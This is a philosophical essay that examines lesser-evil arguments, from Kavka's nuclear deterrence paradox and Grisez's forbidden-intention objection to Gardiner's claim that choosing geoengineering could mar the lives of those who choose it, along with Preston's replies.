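David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, accepts Kavka's reasoning but denies that it has anything to do with American nuclear policy. He compares Kavka's puzzle to a story in which the Devil offers to save seven souls in exchange for yours. Accepting would seem to make you both a hero and a damned soul. Lewis thinks a Christian should refuse to puzzle over this, because the Devil has no power to buy or sell salvation.

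Lewis considers Kavka's case equally bogus when applied to real deterrence, because no president could ever know that retaliation would achieve nothing but vengeance. After a large attack, he would know roughly where some of the bombs had gone off, but not how much of the country would survive or whether the enemy had done its worst. Striking the enemy's unfired missiles might save what remained, or it might achieve nothing and provoke another attack. Lewis thinks launching could well be the right gamble. If so, the president and his officers can, without wickedness, intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right. He also thinks this intention is an ample deterrent, because even a strike aimed only at missiles would destroy much else, and the enemy could not be sure that retaliation would stop there. In his view, officers who intended anything worse would be a needless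 danger and should be removed at once.

So on Lewis's view, the intention that deterrence may need doesn't have to be corrupt. Some supporters of what strategists called existential deterrence held that merely having the weapons is enough to deter. Kavka discussed a policy of this kind in which leaders put off deciding whether to retaliate until an attack comes. He doubted that it would make them any better, because postponing the decision does not show better values if they would choose a massacre when the time came. He also argued that a nation can intend to retaliate even if none of its citizens do, as long as it has the weapons, has plans for using them, and would probably carry the plans out. Each member of a missile crew might secretly oppose retaliation and still fire, because he thinks the others expect it of him.

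Kavka was less confident than Lewis that a limited threat would reliably deter an attack. A future enemy might be much less cautious than the Soviet leaders of the 1980s, and the democracies might recognise this as slowly as they had recognised the danger from Hitler. In the invented example, limited retaliation would kill 20 million people instead of 80 million, and threatening it is the better policy as long as the chance of attack stays below 1.5 per cent. If the chance rose to 5 per cent, expected deaths would be 6 million, compared with 1.8 million under the larger threat. Even the rival's civilians would be worse off, with a million expected deaths instead of 800,000. Lewis replied that a far smaller arsenal had been enough to deter Stalin, and that later Soviet leaders were no bolder.

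Neither philosopher could prove his estimate, and Kavka concluded that we do not know whether the paradox applies to nuclear deterrence. That uncertainty weakens the case for self-corruption in particular. By Kavka's definition, a leader is in a special deterrent situation only if he reasonably believes that he probably has to have the wicked intention. A leader who has no idea whether a decent intention would deter just as well does not meet that condition.

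Lewis also asks what we should think of the officers if the case were real. They would have been right to form the intention, and would now be ready to massacre people, most of them victims of the enemy government. He calls such a man "a strange mixture of good and evil" and sees no need for a single judgement on him, unless there is a Last Judgement. Someone who thinks a lesser evil can mar a whole life therefore has to explain why a single judgement should cover that whole life.

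Lewis finds deliberate self-corruption artificial. He thinks it more likely that a person who was always a mix of good and evil would put off improving himself. If so, he had the fault before he took the post, but the post gave him a reason to keep it, so neither the sign reading nor the change reading quite fits. A survey comparing his attitudes before and after would find no change, even though he might have become a better man without the post.

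### The forbidden intention

In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez (1987) concluded that deterrence was unjustifiable. The New York Review of Books quotes them as holding that common morality requires the West to oppose the Soviets but forbids any intent to kill innocent people.

Grisez (1982) had already set out the argument about intention, with help from Boyle, in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*. He starts from the principle that choosing to kill the innocent is always wrong. Attaching a condition does not make the choice permissible, because it limits when a person will kill without changing his willingness to kill. By his reasoning, a terrorist who will blow up himself and others unless he gets his way is morally a murderer, even if he hopes that nobody will die. Grisez also denies that the deaths are a side effect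 of deterrence. The policy works by threatening people whose lives matter to the Soviet leaders, so those who support it choose the deaths as part of the threat, even if every missile is aimed at a military target. A president who had secretly decided never to fire would deserve personal credit, but the public policy, and the acts of those who sustain it, would still include murderous intent.

Grisez rejects the lesser-evil defence because, he says, there is no scale for weighing such evils, and people who claim to weigh them choose first and then call their choice the lesser evil. He expects that if the Western nations disarmed, the Soviet Union would reduce them to puppets. Even so, he does not regard the choice as a genuine moral dilemma, because he thinks there is always some morally upright course. In his view, the choice itself corrupts the people who take part in deterrence, before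 their attitudes have had time to change. His view differs from the tarnishing objection, which grants that the choice was justified.

Kavka had an answer to examples like the terrorist. James Sterba had used one in which a gunman threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money, and Kavka replied that this threat prevents no injustice. If you had stolen the money from the gunman, and he needed it for an operation to save his child's life, it would no longer be clear that his threat was wrong. Grisez would reply that a good purpose cannot redeem a will to kill, and Kavka had conceded in 1978 that his premise would not satisfy people who forbid wrongful intentions absolutely. They disagree about whether a leader who forms the intention has already done evil, as Grisez thinks, or is only running a small risk of doing evil later, as Kavka thinks.

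Kavka and Grisez are closer on the leader's character than this suggests. In 1987 Kavka accepted that something is morally wrong with both the intention and the person who has it, and denied only that forming it must be wrong. Kavka has the better argument about the choice itself, at least if the numbers are anything like those in the example. Grisez's complaint about weighing is persuasive when someone compares Soviet rule with nuclear war, but much less so when someone compares deaths with deaths. Refusing to make the sincere threat in the example means accepting more than ten times as many expected deaths, and only someone who thinks the prohibition holds whatever the numbers could be comfortable with that. Rejecting Grisez's argument does not commit anyone to supporting nuclear weapons. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, Jeff McMahan calls the objection from wrongful intention probably the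 most widely accepted moral objection to deterrence. He rejects it too, but thinks there are other strong moral arguments against the policy.

### Technologies that work without a threat

Sulphate particles reflect sunlight whatever the people who release them intend. They would cool the Earth just as well if the chemist kept her concern for strangers as if she lost it, so any corruption would be a side effect. Her intention isn't wrongful either, because she means the technology for an emergency in which using it would be right if the lesser-evil argument is sound, whereas N's leaders know that retaliating would be wrong.

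In a footnote that draws on suggestions from Robert Adams, Kavka mentions two exceptions that people might allow to the rule against deliberately making oneself less virtuous. The first covers corruption that is a side effect, as when a social worker joins a gang to reform it and expects to pick up some of its distorted values. The second covers changes in feeling that don't alter a person's acts or dispositions, as when a doctor suppresses his sympathy for patients in unavoidable pain so that he can treat them more effectively. Neither exception covers a leader who corrupts his intentions to deter an attack.

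The chemist could be in either position. If she has to stop picturing the farmers to concentrate on her rainfall figures, she needs to lose some feeling to do her work, as the doctor does. That may be harmless as long as she would still argue for stopping the injections if the figures turned out badly. If she would no longer do so, her dispositions have changed as well as her feelings, and she does not have the doctor's excuse.

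One use of geoengineering would come closer to Kavka's case. A state might threaten to start injections in order to force its neighbours to cut emissions, knowing that the injections would ruin their harvests and that carrying out the threat would be wrong. If the neighbours could see through a bluff, the state would need leaders who were willing to carry it out. Without such a threat, a geoengineering plan does not logically require anyone to become worse. A critic who thinks the work corrupts people anyway needs evidence about the people who do it, such as field studies of weapons scientists and planners.

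## Gardiner's objection to geoengineering as a lesser evil, 2006–2013

When Paul Crutzen argued for research on sulphate injection in 2006, he first emphasised a problem with cleaning up air pollution. Governments were cutting sulphur dioxide emissions to clean the air, but sulphate particles also reflect sunlight, so cleaner air would warm the planet, perhaps by a lot. Crutzen thought cutting greenhouse gases was the best solution to this problem too. As Gardiner reads him, he turned to geoengineering because he did not expect those cuts to happen.

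The lesser-evil argument was at least fourteen years old by 2006. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist who generally opposed geoengineering, recalled that someone had used it in 1992 to overcome the doubts of a National Academy of Sciences panel. This person asked the panel to suppose that later research confidently forecast severe climate change, and that the world had to either cut back its fossil-fuel economy drastically or endure a catastrophe. People would then have to practise geoengineering as the "least evil". Crutzen cited Schneider's account with approval. Schneider remarked that "the messenger is the message", since the argument now came from a Nobel laureate.

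### Arming the future

Gardiner calls Crutzen's reasoning the Arm the Future argument and sets it out in nine steps, which in compressed form are:

1. Cutting emissions is by far the best response to climate change.
2. In the last fifteen years or so there has been little progress on it.
3. There is little reason to expect this to change soon.
4. Unless it does, people may at some point, probably in fifty years or more, have to choose between geoengineering and catastrophe.
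5. Both options are bad.
6. Geoengineering is less bad.
7. So people who have to choose should choose geoengineering.
8. They will not be able to choose it unless serious research starts soon.
9. So the research should start now.

Gardiner thinks the Arm the Future argument is better than two others in use at the time. Some enthusiasts said that geoengineering was the cheapest solution. He replies that they counted only the cost of getting the sulphur into the stratosphere, and that nobody decides whether to have brain surgery by looking at the price of the knife. Ralph Cicerone, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, wanted scientists to agree to a moratorium on testing and deployment but to allow research, partly because he thought knowledge was valuable for its own sake. Gardiner answers that a study of the cheapest way to commit genocide would also add to knowledge. Neither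 reply applies to the Arm the Future argument, because its supporters accept that geoengineering is bad and offer a weighty reason for preparing it anyway.

Gardiner accepts the first two steps but has doubts about the third. If political inertia is so strong that no policy on emissions, clean energy or compensation can succeed, he sees no reason to expect a sensible research programme to do better. He argues at more length against the fourth step, which leaves people with only two options. Even governments that will not regulate emissions could pay for a huge programme to make clean energy very cheap by 2030. They could also help future people by, for instance, storing solar panels for rapid use in an emergency or setting up an international scheme for climate refugees.

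Crutzen also reasons as if research would not change the chance of an emergency. Gardiner reports a common worry that research will make governments less inclined to cut emissions, which would make an emergency more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that an emergency has a 20 per cent chance of happening and would do 100 units of harm, or 60 if the technology were ready. If research does not change that chance, it lowers the expected harm from 20 units to 12. If it makes governments complacent and raises the chance to 35 per cent, the expected harm is 21 units, slightly more than with no research. Nobody knows the real figures, but a supporter of step 9 has to assume that the effect on governments is small.

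People often use "we" in stating the argument, but Gardiner's most original point is that the people who fail to cut emissions now are mostly not the people who will have to choose later. Someone who wrongfully puts others in danger usually owes them more than an evil way out. He should help them find a better one, and compensate them if it is burdensome. Gardiner illustrates this by changing the story of the drowning child. The child is mine, I let her climb into the pond, and I stand and watch because I know that you will jump in. You are old and further away and may have a heart attack, whereas I am young and only want to keep my shoes clean. Few people would think I had done my duty if I had spent the previous year researching better life jackets for you. For Gardiner, even if step 9 is true, it describes only a small part of what the present generation owes. He suggests that the rest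 might include a large compensation fund, or trying a risky form of geoengineering on ourselves so that later people don't have to.

So far, these objections are about the argument, not the character of the people who accept it. If geoengineering turns out not to be the lesser evil, the official who orders it has made a mistake, perhaps an innocent one. The tarnishing objection applies only if the argument is sound.

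### Comparing evils and refusing them

Gardiner then discusses four obstacles to lesser-evil arguments in general, the first of which he calls opacity. People who use these arguments usually ask us to rank two options without describing either properly or asking for our reasons. For geoengineering, he says, they often just assert the ranking in a sentence or two. But "geoengineering" could mean a thirty-year programme under a treaty, with payments to farmers whose rains fail, or an indefinite programme run by one state that pays nobody. A person could reasonably think catastrophe is worse than the first programme but better than the second, so agreeing that "geoengineering" is the lesser evil settles very little.

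Another obstacle is that some people refuse to do evil at all. Immanuel Kant held that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. Most people find this bizarre, particularly when the murderer is a Nazi stormtrooper asking whether there are Jews in the house. But Gardiner then asks what we would say if someone could prevent a great evil by killing his own innocent grandmother in cold blood. Refusing to do that does not look like a fetish about rules. The example shows that step 7 doesn't follow automatically from step 6, but it is a poor parallel for sulphate injection, because the grandmother's death is the means of preventing the evil, while the drought would be a side effect of cooling the planet.

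Gardiner draws a third obstacle from Williams's idea of the unthinkable, that a decent person will not even treat certain acts as options. He can imagine someone objecting that it is wrong to plan for a disaster that we can still prevent and that only our own future failure would bring about. To show the appeal of this attitude, he offers what he calls the Survival Argument. In this argument, catastrophic climate change may plunge the world into chaos, and a family may then have to choose between starving and fighting for survival. Fighting is less bad but requires preparation, so the family should start preparing now. Gardiner asks whether we should therefore build fortified camps in the wilderness, take our children out of school and train them in combat. He thinks it plausible that devoting ourselves to this now would be an unacceptable evasion of responsibility, even if fighting would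 be less bad than starving.

The Survival Argument is a good reply to anyone who would put all our effort into geoengineering. But the family behaves badly mainly because it gives up on the common effort to prevent the disaster. If the parents stored some tinned food in the cellar and kept campaigning for lower emissions, most people would think them prudent. Crutzen wanted emissions cuts as well as research, so he is more like these parents than like the family in the fortified camp. The family is also preparing to fight other people, whereas the chemist hopes her work will protect people everywhere, though it may leave some worse off.

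### Sophie's choice

The last obstacle matters most for the tarnishing objection. In Styron's novel, Sophie saves her son and gives up her daughter to the Nazis. She spends the following years trying to live with what she did, and eventually kills herself.

Gardiner describes two ways of seeing Sophie's death as tragic. Many people think she blames herself wrongly, since others created the monstrous situation and she did the right thing. Gardiner compares the general attitude behind this view to the bumper sticker "Shit Happens". On the other view, which interests him more, Sophie makes no moral mistake and isn't responsible for being in that situation, yet she is right to think that her choice counts morally against her. It has marred her life, and nothing she does later can repair it.

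Gardiner introduces the term "marring evil" for cases like this. An agent incurs a marring evil when she justifiably chooses the lesser evil in a morally tragic situation and thereby becomes open to "a serious negative moral assessment of that agent's life considered as a whole". He adds that the definition probably needs refining. The word "justifiably" separates his claim from ordinary criticism. He suspects that Sophie did not make the best choice available, but he doesn't blame her for that. He also denies that the existence of a better option is what mars her life, so a mother who had chosen perfectly would be in the same position.

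This judgement is milder than Walzer's in that Sophie is not to blame in the usual way, but harsher in that it is permanent. Walzer's politician is guilty of a crime, but he can atone for it and have clean hands again. Because Sophie has nothing to atone for, she cannot remove the judgement on her life in the same way.

Gardiner supports the harsher view by saying that nobody would want to be Sophie, even someone who admired her. That is surely true, but nobody would want to be a mother whose children had both died of typhus either, and we would call that mother's life terrible without making a moral assessment of her. Gardiner concedes in a note that he is not sure whether our reluctance to be Sophie is a moral attitude or one that limits how much morality matters. He is sure only that it involves some kind of evaluation. This is a large concession, because his own definition requires a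 marring evil to lead to a moral assessment.

Gardiner could do better by comparing Sophie with a mother whose daughter the Nazis simply take. Both women lose a child, but only Sophie picked which one, and most people would feel that she has something to live with that the other mother does not. The comparison supports Williams's point about agent-regret, that what we do ourselves matters to us in a special way. It does not by itself show that the choice counts against her. Gardiner reads Sophie as sharing this harsher view, but her own words in the novel do not clearly express it. She says she knows she should not feel bad about something beyond her control, but that the memory is terrible to live with and becomes unbearable when added to the other bad things she has done. A woman who believed herself blameless and still could not bear the memory might say much the same.

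Gardiner connects the dispute about Sophie with the one about genuine moral dilemmas, since people who deny that there are any such dilemmas will also deny that there are marring evils. He uses a weak definition of a dilemma, on which the agent cannot avoid acting in a way that is morally reprehensible "in at least some sense". Sophie's choice can therefore be justified overall and still be reprehensible in some sense. It could hardly be justified on a stronger definition, on which every available act is wrong.

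### Why geoengineering might mar a life

Sophie's case is about a mother and her child, and Gardiner admits that it may seem oddly or even shockingly out of place in a discussion of climate policy. He says that a full explanation of why geoengineering in particular might mar a life would need a much larger project, and that he is only "gesturing at the shape" of the reasons. They are scattered over several pages, and he puts many of them as questions. Put together as an argument, they run roughly as follows:

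1. A choice can count seriously against the life of the person who makes it, even if it is justified.
2. It may do so if it gravely harms innocent people, if it shows arrogance or recklessness, or if it helps to disguise the exploitation of others.
3. Geoengineering may do less harm than a climate catastrophe but harm different people, who are innocent and might otherwise have been safe.
4. Choosing to geoengineer may show arrogance about controlling the Earth and recklessness about the risks to others.
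5. A commitment to geoengineering may be a way for rich nations, or the present generation, to disguise their exploitation of other nations, later generations and other species.
6. So choosing geoengineering may count seriously against the lives of those who choose it, even if the choice is justified.

Given the first two premises, any one of premises 3, 4 and 5 would be enough for the conclusion, but they support different readings of the objection.

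Premise 3 belongs to the verdict reading. It is not about anyone's motives or feelings, and it would apply even to the most conscientious official. In one respect it makes geoengineering worse than Sophie's choice. Sophie's daughter would have died even if Sophie had refused to choose, whereas a farmer who loses his rain to the injections might have been safe without them. Gardiner says people might find it hard to live with having caused such harm. He is probably right, though an official could find it hard even if having caused the harm did not count against her.

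Premise 3 is hard to defend because governments routinely harm some innocent people for the sake of others. A vaccination campaign may save thousands of children and kill two or three through rare reactions, and the children who die might never have caught the disease. Hardly anyone thinks these deaths mar the health minister's life. A defender of premise 3 has to explain why ordering sulphate injections is different. The injections could harm far more people, but they could also save far more. The victims of drought may have had no say, but infants do not consent to vaccination either. The most promising difference is that the vaccine protects people from a natural disease, while the injections would protect them from something that other people wrongly allowed to happen. That is a reason to think worse of those other people, but it doesn't show that the official who orders the injections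 has a marred life.

Premise 4 belongs to the sign reading. Gardiner takes it from climate scientists who opposed Crutzen's proposal or earlier ones. Jeff Kiehl wrote that believing we can control the Earth would be "the ultimate state of hubris", and that the industrial countries would in effect be telling everyone else not to worry about the industrial world's insatiable use of energy. Schneider compared geoengineering to giving a heroin addict massive doses of methadone instead of slowly and surely weaning him off the drug. Gardiner draws on remarks like these to ask what sort of people would choose geoengineering, and whether they would be reckless, obstinate and indifferent to the suffering of others.

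Some people who pursue geoengineering might be reckless. But if sulphate injection really is the best option left, and an official orders it only after considering very carefully the alternatives and who would probably be harmed, her order is not evidence of recklessness. Schneider's comparison with methadone can also support this view, since doctors do prescribe methadone, and whether a doctor is reckless in doing so depends on the patient and on what else she is doing for him. Kiehl's description is a poor fit for Crutzen, who supported research reluctantly and much preferred emissions cuts.

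Premise 5 also concerns a fault that the choice reveals. Gardiner writes that deciding to geoengineer might show how far we are prepared to go to avoid dealing with climate change directly. He compares us to people who have fouled their own nest and will try anything, including imposing huge risks on others, to avoid cleaning it up.

Premises 4 and 5 are more believable than premise 3 as criticisms of real people, but they support the conclusion less. If a person makes a justified choice from bad motives, we think badly of her for her motives, and the choice is only evidence of them. Only premise 3 gives a reason why a justified choice could itself do the marring, as Gardiner's definition requires.

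The change reading hardly appears in Gardiner's work. He comes closest to it when he discusses what he calls institutional momentum, the tendency of big projects to get finished once started, partly because they create institutions whose job is to promote them. In a note he credits the writer Don Maier with adding that people do not like to abandon projects in which they have invested time, money and emotion. If so, after ten years the chemist might no longer want to hear about alternatives to sulphate. Researchers could test this claim about how the work affects the people who do it, but Gardiner uses it to argue for caution about starting research, not to argue that the work mars anyone.

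### Those who cause the emergency and those who must choose in it

Near the end of the paper, Gardiner applies each of his three words for moral damage to a different group. He suggests that a forced decision to geoengineer would mar the lives of those who make it, blight those who caused the emergency, and perhaps even tarnish humanity as such. Elsewhere he departs from this scheme by treating blighting as worse than tarnishing, and "tarnish" is generally his loosest term.

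The people who bring the emergency about have not chosen a lesser evil. By assumption, they could have cut emissions but did not, for fairly modest benefits to themselves. If this blights their lives, it is because serious wrongdoing often does. Criticising them requires no special theory of marring. Premise 5, about disguising exploitation, and most of premise 4 apply mainly to this group.

The people who have to choose in the emergency may be quite different from those who failed to prevent it. Svoboda's small island state has nobody to exploit, so only one of Gardiner's reasons, the harm to innocent people, clearly applies to it. The groups can also overlap. An official who orders geoengineering in 2060 at the age of sixty will have spent four decades as an adult in a society that could have prevented the emergency, and she may have benefited from that failure if she lived in a rich country.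 She is then open to criticism for those decades, though her order would still be the best thing she could do in the circumstances.

Gardiner uses this separation to argue that, if there are marring evils, it must be especially wrong to put other people in a situation where they have to incur one. It is bad to leave someone with a choice between two losses, and worse to leave her with a choice that will damage her moral standing. He gives two examples, neither of which involves geoengineering. In the first, emissions from rich countries may flood Bangladesh and force its people to migrate, so that some parents face choices like Sophie's. In the second, our emissions may change the climate so abruptly that a later generation has to burn large amounts of fossil fuel to avert an immediate disaster, knowing that this will bring further catastrophes on the generation after it.

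A reader who rejects marring evils can accept most of this. The man who forced the choice on Sophie not only killed her daughter but also made Sophie take part. Even if she is blameless, he is to blame for giving her a memory she could not live with. Similarly, if present emissions force an official to decide which regions lose their rain, the emitters have wronged the official as well as the farmers, whether or not her decision counts against her life.

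### Moral corruption comes before the choice

Gardiner also accuses people of moral corruption, by which he means bending moral argument to serve one's own ends, not that geoengineering corrupts those who pursue it. In the book that followed the paper, his model is John and Fanny Dashwood in Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John promises his dying father that he will look after his stepmother and half-sisters, and at first he means to give the sisters three thousand pounds. Fanny talks him down with one reasonable-sounding consideration after another, until he believes he can keep his promise just by helping them move house and sending them fish and game in season.

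Gardiner thinks that climate change exposes the rich of the present generation to the same temptation, because three problems combine in what he calls a perfect moral storm. Emissions from rich countries do much of their harm in poor ones, which have little power to object. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that much of the harm falls on people not yet born, who can't object. Philosophers have no widely convincing theory of what we owe to future people, or of how to act under scientific uncertainty, so bad arguments are hard to expose. The present rich therefore have a strong motive to accept any argument that lets them carry on as before, and nobody is well placed to stop them.

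In Gardiner's account, people first want to go on emitting, so they fail to examine a convenient argument closely, and only then do they decide to rely on geoengineering. Because the corruption comes before the choice and helps explain it, his charge fits the sign reading rather than the change reading, in which the choice comes first. The corruption he describes also differs from that of Kavka's leader, who must become worse in order to do what is needed.

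Gardiner's charge would also need different evidence. Researchers could ask people who have never worked on geoengineering how much proof they want that it is safe, and how much proof they want that a carbon tax will work. If they wanted far less for geoengineering, and especially if those who would pay most under the tax did, his charge would have some support. The two processes could also reinforce each other, since a public that accepts geoengineering because it is convenient may then find it easier to put off cutting emissions. Gardiner's worry that research encourages inertia is of this kind.

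Gardiner describes the main aim of the 2010 paper as surveying the terrain, and says that robust theories of the ethics of geoengineering are some way off. He claims to have shown that the Arm the Future argument is not straightforward or decisive, that it obscures what doing evil might involve, and that people who find it convenient should be suspicious of it. He does not conclude that choosing geoengineering as the lesser evil would certainly mar anyone.

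### From marred lives to distorted debate

In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011), Gardiner discussed geoengineering in chapter 10, in the part of the book on moral corruption, directly after the chapter on the Dashwoods. Replying to a group of critics in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm* (2013), he wrote that the geoengineering chapter was about the danger that people would use the technology to pass the burden of their emissions on to others. It was not about whether geoengineering could ever be justified. He thought that it could, and that the circumstances that would justify it might arise.

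One critic, the philosopher Christopher Preston, had objected that talk of corruption was unfair to researchers, who seemed to be genuinely trying to help, and put them on the defensive. Gardiner replied that he had been worried about the corruption of public discussion, not of researchers. By corruption he meant ways of talking and thinking that keep people from seeing a problem properly. He thought that if anyone was at fault, it was more likely the governments and publics that accept a bad argument than the scientists who offer it. He added that where public discussion is corrupted, scientists' intentions might make little difference. In his experience, many scientists already feared that their research would be used to make things worse.

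On this account, the chemist need not be at fault. She may offer the lesser-evil argument in good faith, and a government may then use it as an excuse. That possibility is a reason for her to think hard about whether to offer the argument, and to say loudly what else she thinks the government should do, but it is no reason to think she has become a worse person.

Gardiner's reply also contains a better objection to step 6 than any in the earlier paper. He calls it the paradox of political inertia. Crutzen turned to geoengineering because governments would not make sacrifices for other people. But a decent geoengineering programme would also require such sacrifices. Governments would have to compensate the victims of drought, share control with poor countries, and keep cutting emissions so that the injections could one day stop. A government that will not act on emissions may not do any of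 this either. Supporters who call geoengineering the lesser evil tend to have the decent programme in mind, but the one governments would actually deliver might be much worse. Gardiner had seen some of this himself. He withdrew from a report by the Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, largely because it proposed to leave international cooperation to a coalition of willing countries, which in practice seemed to mean well-resourced ones.

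A supporter can reply that sulphate is cheap and emissions cuts are not, so inertia may block the cuts without stopping the injections. That answers the worry that nothing will happen, but it makes the other worry worse, because a government in a hurry can leave out the compensation and shared control, which are the expensive parts.

In *What's the Question?*, the introduction to his chapter *Geoengineering and Moral Schizophrenia*, Gardiner (2013) accuses people who argue from emergency of being ethically short-sighted, because they ignore how we got into this position and why we aren't trying harder to get out. He also thinks such arguments are often "morally schizophrenic", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Michael Stocker and uses to mean a combination of contradictory attitudes, not the illness. In his view, people appeal to a very strong duty to protect the world from catastrophe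 when they argue for geoengineering, but decline to act on that duty when it would require them to cut emissions.

Gardiner calls this mechanism creative myopia. Someone gives strong moral reasons for an action, but they favour it only because that person has already ruled out better options, from lesser motives that the same reasons condemn. For example, a father might say that nothing matters more than his children's safety, and so make them wear helmets in the car. He does this because the brakes are failing and he would rather spend the money on a holiday than on repairs. Given the bad brakes, helmets may even be the best protection the children have, but if he cared about safety as much as he says, he would mend the brakes.

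This makes the sign reading more precise than it was in 2010. The fault is now an inconsistency between the reasons people give and the other things they do, which an observer can check, rather than a general arrogance guessed at from the decision to geoengineer. The charge would no longer apply to a country that began cutting its emissions as fast as it could and prepared sulphate injection in case that was not enough.

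Applying the charge to a whole society, as Gardiner does, raises a problem. He says that most of the chapter is about the reasoning of collectives such as humanity, the dominant nations and the world's affluent. Suppose a third of a country's voters want both emissions cuts and geoengineering research, a third want neither, and a third want only the research because they think the cuts cost too much. Two-thirds then support the research and two-thirds oppose the cuts, so the country does the research without the cuts and looks as inconsistent as the father with the helmets. Yet every voter may be consistent, and those who believe in a strong duty to prevent catastrophe voted for the cuts.

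Gardiner has a partial answer. He says that humanity or the present generation should, in a sense, be unified enough to act as a single agent, and that people argue in public as if it were, but he does not claim that it is. He also says that he wants to improve those arguments, not to establish who is guilty. If a government justifies its research by citing a duty it ignores elsewhere, the justification is bad, however consistent the voters are. But this is a criticism of a public argument and no longer concerns a stain on anyone's life.

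Despite the change of emphasis, Gardiner still thought that more mattered than whether geoengineering was justified. *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering* (Gardiner 2013) considers the argument that geoengineering might be justified for nations severely threatened by climate change, and that developed nations ought to help them by doing the research. Gardiner finds two versions of this argument wanting. He also maintains that, whether or not the desperate nations would be justified, we overlook other important ethical questions if we ask only that one. For a nation like the island state, one of these is how it came to be desperate while others, who could have prevented it, offered to help with the research.

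## Two early replies to Gardiner, 2011–2016

Christopher Preston, the philosopher who thought talk of corruption unfair to researchers, replied to Gardiner in *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable* (2011). He argued that if the rich countries have already disgraced themselves by failing to cut emissions, trying to cool the planet may not disgrace them much further. But he also argued, in the first half of the paper, that environmental ethics, his own field, contains a strong presumption against geoengineering, meaning a reason that decides the matter unless something weightier opposes it.

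### The presumption against managing the sky

Preston begins with a remark by David Keith, a geoengineering researcher who loves the far north. Keith said that using the technology to save Arctic sea ice would mean admitting that we live on a managed planet, a zoo in which people are both the animals and the keepers. Bill McKibben had lamented global warming in similar terms in 1989, but nobody had intended that warming, and Preston thinks the intention matters. He borrows the philosopher Keekok Lee's distinction between natural things, which come about without human design, and artefacts, which embody a human purpose. A climate that people cooled on purpose would be an artefact, while one warmed by exhaust fumes is damaged but not an artefact.

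Preston argues that geoengineering would be wrong in itself, even if we could get used to it as Europeans got used to managed landscapes centuries ago. He draws on environmental philosophers who otherwise disagree. Paul Taylor, who thought nature had moral importance apart from human interests, held that we have a duty not to manage natural systems. Eugene Hargrove, who wanted to preserve nature for its beauty, also wanted people to leave its creative processes alone. Preston traces this shared view to the age of the Earth. The planet is about 4.6 billion years old, and our first toolmaking ancestors lived about 2 million years ago, so processes free of human influence produced nearly everything that environmentalists value. He suspects that many of his colleagues would put geoengineering in Williams's category of the unthinkable.

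This presumption concerns what people do to the Earth, and it would hold even if the injections harmed nobody and the people in charge were modest and careful. It therefore doesn't show that carrying out the injections would make those people worse. But it helps explain why so many scientists used the word "hubris".

Preston then asks whether anything could outweigh the presumption. He imagines that people had never released large amounts of greenhouse gas and that the world was warming naturally at the same dangerous rate, and he doubts that environmental philosophers would want everybody to do nothing. Refusing to intervene would mean valuing the Earth's processes above millions of lives, which he calls ecofascism by omission. Many species that environmentalists care about would die as well. One reviewer told him that this begged the question against people who put ecological systems first.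 The complaint is fair, but those people have to accept the deaths.

We can test Gardiner's argument with the same thought experiment. In a naturally warming world, nobody caused the problem, so geoengineering cannot be a way to avoid cleaning up after ourselves. An official who orders the injections still deprives some farmers of rain. If her life would be marred even in that world, harming the farmers is enough to mar it. Most people would probably judge her as they would the health minister who orders a vaccination campaign, and would not think her life marred. If so, much of the feeling that geoengineering would disgrace us comes from our having caused the warming, as Preston argues in his main reply to Gardiner.

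### Does an existing stain make a further one cheaper?

Gardiner had written that a decision to geoengineer would cross a new threshold of recklessness and mark a "continued and deepening failure". Preston takes up the word "continued". He argues that we should be ashamed of failing to cut emissions although we knew where they were leading, and that we have already failed. "The moral damage has already been done", he writes, so talk of a further stain may be beside the point.

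Taken alone, this argument proves too much, because it would also excuse further fraud by a man who has already lost his good name by cheating his customers. We would think worse of him if he cheated them again. Gardiner's phrase also included the word "deepening", which Preston quotes but does not address separately. Preston does concede that being blighted does not entitle anyone to do more evil.

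A life can be marred beyond repair and still get worse. Someone who has killed one person can never undo it, and he becomes worse if he kills another. If marring were all or nothing, a life already beyond repair could not get any worse, so existing marring could make further marring matter less. Preston takes "blighting" to be Gardiner's word for marring that nothing can redeem, which may suggest that marring is all or nothing.

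The first half of Preston's paper also weakens the argument in the second, because he says there that people take on "much clearer responsibility" for a climate they alter on purpose than for one they alter by accident. *Carbon Emissions, Stratospheric Aerosol Injection, and Unintended Harms* (2017) likewise starts from the premise that intention matters when people assign blame for harm. If responsibility for a deliberately cooled climate is clearer, it is at least partly new, so people cannot already have incurred all of it through past emissions.

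### Geoengineering as amends

Preston relies more on his suggestion that geoengineering might be "a serious attempt to make amends". If people did it to reduce suffering and protect other species, it might not add to the blight, and some might even admire it as a kind of ecological restoration. In a note, he cites Benjamin Hale and W. P. Grundy's warning that repairing the climate would never erase the blame for having damaged it. The remaining question is whether making amends would add a new moral stain.

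The sign reading takes the choice as evidence of a fault such as recklessness, but a person who is trying to repair damage is not, on the face of it, showing arrogance or indifference. Preston adds evidence that the supporters of research were not simply avoiding emissions cuts. The Royal Society's 2009 report on geoengineering recommended considering it only as part of wider climate policy, and the organisers of a conference at Asilomar in March 2010 called for a strong commitment to cutting emissions. By Preston's count, four of Gardiner's five main arguments assume to some extent that the present generation would pay for a little research and do little else. He also notes that scientists who expect to need the technology in their own lifetimes are not passing the problem to their grandchildren.

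These are good points about the scientists, but they are a weaker defence of governments, which did not have to follow the scientists' advice. Preston himself calls the efforts of the time inadequate. A country that pays for research into sulphate injection while its emissions keep rising has not made amends, whatever its scientific academy recommends.

The Yale Blog's short 2014 piece *On the Ethics of Climate Engineering* attacked the same part of Gardiner's case more bluntly. It called it misguided to describe geoengineering as a "tarnishing evil" and as a "reckless, callous, and shallow" response to the climate problem. All three adjectives describe the character of the people who pursue geoengineering. An argument that they need not have these traits would answer the sign reading, but Gardiner could still say that harm to innocent people mars a life that is neither reckless nor callous.

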